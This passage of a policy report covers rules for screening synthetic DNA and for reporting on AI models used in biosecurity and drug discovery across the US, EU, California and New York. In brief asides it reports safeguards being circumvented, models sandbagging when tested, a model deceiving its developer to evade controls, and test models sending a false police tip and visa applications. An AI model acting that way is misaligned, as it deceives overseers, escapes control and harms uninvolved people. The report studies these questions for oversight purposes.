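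4. If the service flags an order, it reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern that it cannot resolve.
5. The supplier keeps the screening records, and records of its dealings with the customer, for at least eight years.

A flagged order is not necessarily suspicious, since vaccine developers routinely work with dangerous pathogens. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier had to find out whether a customer who placed a flagged order had a legitimate use for the material. In its guidance on that framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told suppliers to ask whether the customer was the end user and, if the DNA would be passed to someone else, to assess that recipient's legitimacy too. A supplier that is still in doubt would normally refuse the sale.

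Benchtop synthesizers need a different check because no supplier handles each order. Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions approved by NIST.

The screening service now reports directly to the authorities, which is an important change. A supplier has a commercial reason to accept a customer's explanation, and under the older arrangement the government might never have heard about an order the supplier accepted. Now the authorities should hear about the order whether or not the supplier accepts it. They will also receive many reports about legitimate research, so the FBI will need someone who knows enough biology to sort them. NIST has yet to standardise reporting deadlines.

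### Why a refusal needs a report as well

A supplier that turns a customer away protects only itself, because the customer can try another company. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder of biosecurity work, has two goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen their orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

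Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that the 90% applies to them. A malicious customer who picked a supplier at random would then be caught with a probability of

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If a project needed three such orders, each from a supplier chosen at random, the chance that at least one supplier would notice is

1 − 0.28^3 ≈ 0.98

An alert supplier that refuses an order only delays the project. If it also reports the order, an investigator has a name and may be able to find the customer's other orders. The calculation is optimistic, because a malicious customer would not choose suppliers at random. Sentinel Bio therefore wants public information to leave such a customer unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That aim is hard to reconcile with a public list of approved suppliers, which honest scientists need in order to comply.

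### Private buyers and the bill in Congress

The November policy applies only to recipients of federal life-sciences funding, so a start-up funded only by private investors may buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. A supplier that also serves universities will probably screen the start-up's orders too, but NTI notes that nothing requires it to. Suppliers that serve only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

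Scientists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but saw other limits, according to the Chinese summary *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found some key terms vague and expected a large extra burden on institutions' biosafety staff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule applies only in the United States and does not cover synthesizers already in use. She favored spending more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

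The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the full system will not apply until October 2027. Like the order on AI reporting, the system is executive policy, so a later president can change it.

S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give screening a stronger legal basis. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the bill becoming law, to regulate everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the buyer.

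Under the bill, suppliers would have to screen all orders, verify customers and submit to audits, including surprise tests with simulated malicious orders. They would also use a system for comparing orders across companies without exposing customers' data. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, puts the maximum penalties at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Fines of that size would hurt a small supplier, but a large one might worry more about losing every customer with a federal grant, since grant recipients would be forbidden to buy from a supplier that broke the rules.

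The bill would also protect honest users. According to an unofficial summary by CongressDocket, it offers quicker review for legitimate institutions, exemptions for harmless sequences and expert help with ambiguous orders. Customer information would be exempt from public-records requests. The summary mentions no separate duty to report suspicious orders to the police, so the November policy may be stronger there.

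The Senate bill and a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending in mid-November. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and aims for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

Support for a law is unusually broad. An open letter of 3 June 2026, republished as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did Nobel laureates, former national security officials and leaders of American synthetic DNA companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". Senator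 Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted this passage to the director of OSTP three weeks later.

The AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, and the letter would place little burden on them, though they may still be right. The DNA companies had their own reason to sign, because firms that screen carefully compete with firms that save money by not screening, and a law would bind both. Anthropic also proposed duties for its own industry that month. The Congressional Research Service describes a framework under which developers of frontier models would test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency.

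### Screening in Britain and the European Union

Britain's October 2024 guidance on screening synthetic DNA is voluntary for suppliers and users. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act includes binding checks on suppliers.

American rules may affect suppliers abroad before these governments agree on rules of their own. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This is plausible for companies that sell to American universities, but a supplier that serves only its home market would not have this incentive.

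### Customer checks at cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory is well placed to notice misuse because it knows what the customer wants done and sees the results, whereas a DNA supplier sees only a sequence and an AI developer may see only a design. But the American policy regulates the purchase of DNA and synthesis machines and does not cover the sale of experiments. The OPCW's advisers recommended identity checks for vendors of synthesis-planning software, and the same reasoning applies to laboratories that carry out the plans.

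An intermediary can also make a supplier's checks less useful. When a cloud laboratory orders DNA for a client, the supplier's customer is the laboratory, which may be respectable. The supplier needs to ask who will use the material, and the laboratory needs to know. If the supplier doesn't ask and the laboratory doesn't know, each may assume that the other has checked.

Automated laboratories can't yet do everything a human scientist can. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a project in which the company Ginkgo Bioworks let OpenAI's GPT-5 design and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Yet experts told Teran that most cloud laboratories could automate only particular procedures and could not switch flexibly between tasks. This inflexibility limits misuse for now and gives governments some time to set rules before the laboratories become more capable.

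Monrad and colleagues report that Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies, which carry out experiments for other firms. They consider reporting signs of misuse to the police increasingly important, alongside refusals and limits on access, and want to develop ways to do it. A laboratory could begin with measures that DNA suppliers already know: verifying the customer, asking about the purpose of hazardous work, keeping records and reporting whatever remains unexplained.

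### The 24-hour rule for explosives precursors

The European Union already has a reporting duty of this kind for chemicals that people can use to make explosives. Many of these chemicals have ordinary uses in homes, farms and factories, so the sellers are often general retailers. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, requires sellers and online marketplaces to report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Businesses must also report significant thefts and disappearances of the chemicals within 24 hours of discovering them.

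A seller needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, not proof that a customer is planning an attack. The regulation's examples include customers who are unclear about the intended use, want an unusual quantity or refuse to prove their identity. These resemble the signs of misuse that the OPCW's advisers proposed, but sellers of explosives precursors have a legal duty to act on them.

The 24 hours begin when the seller first suspects a transaction, so a deadline alone would reward sellers for not checking, since they might never have anything to report. The regulation addresses this by requiring sellers to have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions.

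A similar duty for chemical design software would have required Ekins to report the strangers who asked him for help with chemical weapons. He would have had a day to give their names to a designated office. The MegaSyn test itself would not have led to a report, because it involved no customer or transaction.

Such a duty would miss people who download an open model, as would the hotline that Ekins and colleagues proposed. It would fall mainly on companies that keep some control over their tools, so it should be light enough not to push them towards releasing the model files instead.

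### Would checks at the physical step be enough?

There is a good case for the view that reports from AI developers are unnecessary if suppliers and laboratories can stop a dangerous design from becoming a substance. A check on DNA works the same way whether the customer used a frontier model, an old program or a textbook. It also covers people who run open models at home, whom a duty on developers would miss. Suppliers are easier to find than the developers of more than a thousand biological tools, and a sequence is easier to check than a scientist's intentions.

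The trial in which language models gave novices little help with laboratory work also supports concentrating on the physical step. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not work. An authority that collected reports about designs would spend much of its time on molecules and sequences that nobody could use.

The argument is much weaker for chemistry, because a small toxic molecule contains no DNA, so no gene-synthesis company will ever see it. The Chemical Weapons Convention controls ingredients of known weapons, but a new molecule may need different ones. Contract manufacturers could check the molecules customers order, as DNA suppliers check sequences, but the American screening policy does not apply to these manufacturers. Much of drug discovery concerns small molecules, so a rule for the industry cannot rely on DNA screening alone.

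Even in biology the checks are incomplete. The American policy still does not cover private buyers, foreign suppliers or older machines, and Gronvall notes that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) regards DNA screening and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that the authorities lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up with the technology. AI-designed sequences may also weaken screening that relies on lists of known threats.

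Reports from AI developers could help address these weaknesses. NIST has to decide what screening services should look for, and developers may be the first to learn that a model can produce designs the services would miss. A confidential report to NIST could lead to a better test before anyone exploited the gap. Developers would need to report on only a few capabilities, not describe every model.

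AI companies may also see signs of misuse before a customer orders anything. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people had got round its models' biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. The case shows that an AI company can have information DNA suppliers lack, but that such information can point to innocent people. A report from the company would be more useful if investigators could compare it with experiments or orders for DNA.

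*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate subjects for prevention. Covering all four is sounder than choosing one, but the duties need not be equally heavy. An authority can impose lighter duties on AI developers where suppliers check every order. It has reason to impose heavier ones where nobody checks physical production, as when a company designs small molecules and has a contractor make them.

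## What AI laws and drug regulators already require

In late 2026, a company that designs small molecules with its own AI and has a contractor make them has almost nothing to report about that AI in either the European Union or the United States. AI laws in both places focus on very large general-purpose models, so the firm that supplies the company's chemists with a chatbot may have a great deal to report. Drug regulators become interested in AI when a company uses AI results as evidence that a medicine is safe or effective, which is usually years after the design work.

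### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All providers of these models must keep documentation and share information with regulators, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must do much more. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in the revoked American order. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable.

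The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main duties. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

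Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider sends the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes its safeguards and their limits, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The provider may redact only what national security law requires, and must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

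This declaration is fuller than the one the United States proposed in 2024, because the company has to defend its decision to release the model as well as answer questions. The European code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic risks, so a company that follows it has to hand over the results of tests of whether its models could help with such weapons. Sofi understated the European rules in April 2026 by writing that no existing law specifically addresses companies' tests of this kind.

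The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them started a year later, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, examine models or order a recall. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold and expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Without more staff, the AI Office could receive more reports than it can read, most of them about models no longer among the most capable.

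### When harm becomes a "serious incident"

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
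- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, to the list of reportable incidents. It also sets deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
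| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model contributed to it. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, which would help investigators see how someone got past a model's safeguards.

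Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

The MegaSyn test would not have been a serious incident even if the rules had covered the software, because a list of 40,000 possible poisons harms nobody until someone makes one. The code takes some account of near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. If a near miss seriously undermines a company's argument that its model is safe, the company must update its Model Report, though the only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time".

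### The exemption for scientific research

Most AI for drug discovery falls outside these rules. The Act exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research and development, and the July 2026 amendments kept that exemption, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

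*EU AI Act* (Choi, Cowlishaw et al., 2025), an article by lawyers at Covington & Burling, concludes that the Act is unlikely to apply directly to AI in drug discovery, both because of the research exemption and because discovery tools don't fit any of the categories the Act regulates. The lawyers also explain why this might seem reasonable. Researchers use the tools to gain scientific insight, and the resulting medicines are tested separately before patients take them. Those tests protect patients, but they offer no protection against someone who uses the same tool to look for a poison.

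The exemption depends on why a developer built the AI, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become exempt when chemists start using it. Its provider still has to send its Model Report. A toxicity predictor that a drug company built for its own research is exempt, even if it is better than the chatbot at proposing poisons.

A drug company may still have duties for other products, such as AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, which the Act counts as "high-risk". The July amendments postponed the duties for these devices by a year from August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

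### A protein model outside the rules

A company that sells access to a biological model may not be able to claim that the model serves only research. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that the largest version of the protein-generating model ESM3 falls outside the research exemption for this reason. Even so, the duties for general-purpose models do not seem to apply to it.

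Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The 2023 US executive order used the same threshold to single out biological models, which the European guidelines appear to exclude by requiring these kinds of output.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how the rules apply to ESM3, a model that works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. ESM3 can't hold a conversation, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what they exclude. Since a model must be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk, the Commission cannot simply designate ESM3 as a systemic risk. This is odd, because the Act's criteria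 for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

The paper gives the training compute of ESM3's smallest version, which anyone can download, as 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That is probably a mistake. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and the training data came to 771 billion tokens. The rule of thumb used earlier gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

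operations for one pass through the data. Developers would have had to repeat the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure. Hopkins attributes about 10^24 operations to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and this fits much better. The correction makes the gap wider. If the Commission dropped the language test, the large version would pass the remaining test of 10^23 operations, but the small one would still be far below it. The large version is available only through an interface with safety filters, so the rule would cover the version that is harder to misuse.

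Hopkins suggests that the AI Office could treat protein and DNA sequences as languages, or accept that a model can be general-purpose within biology. Qureshi and colleagues make similar proposals. They think the easiest short-term remedy is to designate models under a broader reading of "general-purpose", preferably with new guidelines as well. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose would be more robust, but would take years. They also suggest using other laws, such as the EU's export controls, which don't currently list the weights of biological models.

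How urgent this is depends on how much ESM3 could help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues judged from the model's documentation, without running experiments, that it might make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. Their legal argument is stronger than this evidence of danger, and it applies to any future protein model, including a much more hazardous one.

### Why biological risk reports are hard to compare

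The companies that do report to the AI Office choose many of their own methods. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that this makes oversight difficult. Companies use different tests, baselines and formats. They mostly test the version of a model that the public uses. Officials can see little of how companies respond when they discover a new biological risk.

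A baseline is what people achieve without the model. Suppose five of 100 novices complete a laboratory planning task with only the internet, and ten of 100 do so with a new chatbot. One company might report that the chatbot doubled the success rate, and another that it raised the rate by five percentage points. A third might compare the new chatbot with its previous one and report no increase. An official comparing these reports could easily rank the models wrongly.

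Tests with experts are even harder to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that only Anthropic was running trials of how much its models help experts with biological tasks, and that outsiders could not repeat them. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which would make it look safer than it is.

Some developers have "trusted access" programmes, which give vetted customers abilities that are unavailable in the public version. A vaccine company is an obvious candidate, since ordinary safeguards may block its legitimate questions about viruses. In that case, test results for the public version reveal little about what the company's employees, or someone who stole their passwords, could do with the less restricted version.

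GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- test the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up procedures for monitoring models after release, passing on warnings and reporting biological incidents;
- report how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse;
- decide in advance which response follows when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

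A standard format would be the quickest of these to introduce, and it would let the AI Office see which company's results differed from the others', but it would not make a weak test stronger. An earlier study, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, so companies would first have to settle what to measure.

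In February 2026, SecureBio announced that the AI Office had chosen it, as part of a group that includes GovAI, to develop evaluations of biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). Officials who can run the same test on every model depend less on how each company describes its results. But the contract supports the AI Act, so it will probably cover large general-purpose models.

### California and New York

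In the United States, states have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, whereas the 2024 federal proposal looked at single training runs. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties. A large drug company earns that much, but the law would apply to it only if it trained a frontier model. Adapting someone else's model would not normally be enough, because the company itself must use, or plan to use, the required amount of computing.

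The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model might do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count.

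Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

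Only the last of these can require a report before anyone is harmed. If a customer extracted instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot, the duty to report would not apply unless an attack followed.

Officials could learn more from a less noticed part of the law, which requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. The requirement covers models the public has never seen, which outsiders know least about. A similar duty for drug companies would apply to software like MegaSyn, which its owners used in-house.

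California exempts incident reports from public-records requests but lets officials share them with the federal government and other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Employees who report dangers have legal protection, and members of the public can also report incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after changes that brought it closer to California's law. It covers frontier models developed or operated in New York and exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must register by filing a statement of who they are and who owns them before they develop,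 deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They will also share the cost of running the scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

The table compares the rules on incidents. The New York fines are those that the governor's office announced, according to JD Supra.

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or designated | Above 10^26 operations | Much the same as California |
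| Smallest harm from a poisoning that counts | Serious harm to one person | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
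| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a man uses a frontier chatbot to help him poison a colleague, who survives after weeks in hospital. The provider learns of the chatbot's role on 20 March. The EU code requires it to send a first report by 4 April. California's rules don't require a report, because the chatbot did as the man asked and only one person was hurt. If the man had used a chemical design model instead, none of the three laws would have required its developer to report anything.

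California's legislature recognised in the law that smaller developers' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. For now, the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

### Attempts in Congress to override the states

Congress may replace these state laws before New York's has had much effect. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft House bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

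Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Developers prefer one national rule to several state rules, and a national office could more easily compare reports from across the country. Officials could learn more or less than they do now, depending on what the federal law required in place of the state reports. Suspending the state laws without a substitute would end the only incident reports that American developers of frontier models must file under a statute written for AI.

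New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This would spare companies from filing twice.

### Two incidents that authorities heard about late

Anthropic told the authorities about the false police tip in Philadelphia and the first of the visa applications months after its models sent them. Both cases show how these rules would work in practice.

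Neither event would clearly have required a report under the European or Californian rules. Nobody died or was hurt, and neither event disrupted critical infrastructure or made a catastrophe more likely. The European Act also excludes tests before a model's release unless they take place in real-world conditions, and it isn't clear whether a test that reaches a real website by accident counts.

Even if the false tip had counted as a reportable event, California would have given the company 15 days from discovery to report it. A company that discovered such an event on 25 September would have until 10 October.

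New York's 72-hour deadline could fall later than California's, even though it looks much stricter. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor wrote that the 72 hours start when a developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. If the same company investigated until 20 October before deciding that the event qualified, its report would be due on 23 October, almost two weeks after California's. A company could therefore delay its report by prolonging the investigation.

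Companies should be required to look for incidents, as sellers of explosives precursors are in the EU. This is better than starting the reporting deadline at the incident itself, since a company cannot report what it doesn't know about. The Code of Practice partly requires this. It warns that records may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices a serious incident, and commits companies to keeping track of relevant information beforehand and to checking outside sources, such as police and media reports. Checking outside sources would not have helped in Philadelphia, where only the company's own logs could show that the tip came from an AI model.

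The same weakness would affect drug discovery. Suppose a drug company is testing an AI agent that accidentally orders a toxic ingredient from a real supplier, and the supplier cancels the order. Nobody is hurt, so there is no serious incident. An authority would still want to hear about it, because another supplier might have shipped the ingredient.

### What drug regulators ask about AI

Drug companies already send regulators enormous amounts of information, some of which now concerns AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on the subject in January 2025. It sets out a seven-step method for deciding whether a model's results are credible enough to support a decision about a medicine:

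1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Describe the "context of use", meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence there is.
3. Assess the risk, from how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model is reliable enough.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
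7. Decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

Suppose a company uses a model to predict whether a new heart drug will damage the liver. If it relies on the prediction to justify skipping a safety study, the risk is high, and the FDA will want strong evidence that the model works. If the company uses the same model two years earlier to choose which of 500 compounds to make first, it does not have to send the FDA anything about it, because the FDA's draft guidance expressly excludes drug discovery.

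The FDA must approve a medicine before a company can sell it, but that approval does not cover the software that first proposed the molecule. Copo (2025), however, suggests in *AI in drug discovery* that a system that designs a new molecule could require rigorous validation and full approval in advance.

In a 2024 paper described by Choi and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency similarly considered AI in drug discovery to have a low regulatory impact where poor performance would mainly hurt the developer, for example by wasting its money on bad candidates. If a model's results form part of the evidence that the agency reviews, the company should follow the principles for laboratory and animal studies, including those on computer systems and data integrity. The agency also advises companies to check discovery models and their data for bias and ethical problems as good practice, but this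 advice does not require a report.

Both regulators therefore see mostly the molecules that companies believe are safe. A company has no reason to seek approval for a compound that its model rejected as too toxic, but those rejected compounds, like epibatidine, are the ones that could interest a poisoner.

One of the regulators' methods would still be useful against misuse. Copo describes plans under which a company decides in advance which changes to a model are significant, logs every version and asks for a new review after a significant change. If such a plan had covered MegaSyn, reversing the toxicity score would have been an obvious change to record. At present, a company would have such a plan only for a model whose results it intends to show the regulator, and its purpose would be to protect patients.

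### Which duties apply to which models

The last table applies the rules to a frontier model, a biological AI model such as ESM3, and a small chemical design model such as a toxicity predictor. It assumes that the frontier model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and is on sale in the EU, California and New York.

| Duty | Frontier model | Biological AI model | Small chemical design model |
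|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Model Report and serious incident reports | Yes | Probably not, unless the Commission reads "general-purpose" more broadly and designates it | No |
| California: incident reports, and risk summaries from large developers | Yes | No, because it is too small | No |
| New York, from January 2027: incident reports, and registration of large developers | Yes | No, because it is too small | No |
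| FDA: evidence that the model is credible | Only if its results support a decision about a medicine | Same | Same, but not for early discovery |
| European Medicines Agency: compliance with standards for safety studies | Only if its results form part of the evidence under review | Same | Same, but not for early discovery |

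## How a reporting rule for AI in drug discovery could be put together

A rule that filled the gap left by today's AI laws and drug regulators would have to cover small companies that work in private, without overwhelming officials with reports about ordinary medicines. It could borrow from older reporting regimes, and researchers have published three designs for AI reporting rules that suggest ways to combine the borrowed elements. All three focus on frontier models, so they would need changes to suit a drug company.

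### The regimes compared

The table compares nine regimes on the six questions that any reporting duty raises. Commerce never finalised the 2024 proposal, and the forms under the Biological Weapons Convention are voluntary.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Check | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Companies, through their governments | Weight of chemicals | Sites, chemicals, amounts | National authority, then OPCW | Inspections | Questions to the state |
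| Nuclear Additional Protocol | States | Research on the fuel cycle | Short description and location | IAEA | Comparison with other evidence | Questions, then perhaps a visit |
| Biological Weapons Convention | States | A yearly date | Laboratories, biodefence, outbreaks | Other members | None | Nothing |
| US pathogen policy | Scientists and institutions with federal money | A possible dangerous outcome | Statement with each application | Funding agency | Audits of "no" answers | Review, or loss of funding |
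| US DNA screening | Screening services and suppliers | A flagged sequence or unresolved concern | The order | FBI and other authorities | NIST tests the services | Investigation |
| EU explosives rules | Sellers | Suspicion, theft or loss | The transaction | National contact point | Sellers must have detection procedures | Investigation |
| US AI proposal of 2024 | Large AI developers | 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Plans, security, test results | Commerce Department | Follow-up questions | Not specified |
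| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the largest general models | 10^25 operations, or a serious incident | Risk assessment and test results | AI Office | AI Office can examine models | Fines or recall |
| California | Frontier developers | 10^26 operations, then an incident or a date | Incidents and risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Reports from employees and the public | Fines for breaking the law |

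The better checks, such as the IAEA's use of export records, also draw on information from outside the report. Officials who read an AI company's report usually have little to compare it with.

Reporting triggers based on weights, sequences or counts of operations are easy to apply, but none of them would identify a small chemical design model. Reporting for such a model would have to depend on the answers to a few factual questions.

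### A national registry of models

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that each country keep a confidential database of advanced AI models. A developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. The entry would describe in plain language what the model does and any other major uses the developer had noticed. It would also give the model's size, training compute, security and test results, and the type and source of its training data.

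Developers would not need a licence or have to run new tests. Twice a year they would confirm that the entry was still correct, or update it. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports Washington had proposed would put constant pressure on companies, while yearly ones would go out of date.

In their example, a model would qualify if it met any one of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
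- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning those it uses while running;
- at least 10^23 operations, together with either training mainly on data from a high-risk field or a demonstrated ability to make weapons or other serious harm in that field easier.

The high-risk fields include biological sequences, cyber security and "the effect of chemicals on humans". Toxicity predictors fit that last description exactly, but the compute condition would exclude nearly all of them. The large chemical design model in the earlier example took 6 × 10^20 operations to train, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold. Even without the compute condition, MegaSyn would have been exempt because the company used it in-house.

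Drug companies often retrain their models as new laboratory results come in. Under the proposal, they could register a family of similar models together and keep full details only for the most capable versions. A new version would need a full entry if, for example, it exceeded the earlier ones by 20% in size, training compute or data, or did much better on a test of a dangerous capability. This would save paperwork, but reversing MegaSyn's toxicity score did not change the model's size, training compute or data, and nobody was testing it for dangerous capabilities. Developers of chemical design models should therefore also have to report changes to what a model rewards.

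The registry would rely mainly on customers for enforcement. Businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was registered. They would do this on a public page that showed only whether a model was on the register. A developer who failed to register would lose sales and pay a fine linked to turnover. This could work well against a company that sells design software, but a company that uses its software only in-house would risk just the fine, and only if someone found out about the model.

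The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains a simpler register. It would list large frontier developers and disclose who owns them, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. Officials could use it to find out whom to call in an emergency, but not which models each company has.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, Joe O'Brien and colleagues consider what should happen when someone discovers that a model can do something dangerous. They interviewed 66 experts and borrowed their basic idea from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can repair it before telling the public. A government office, the coordinator, would receive reports from "finders" and pass the important ones to "defenders", who can do something about them. One of their scenarios concerns a biological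 design tool:

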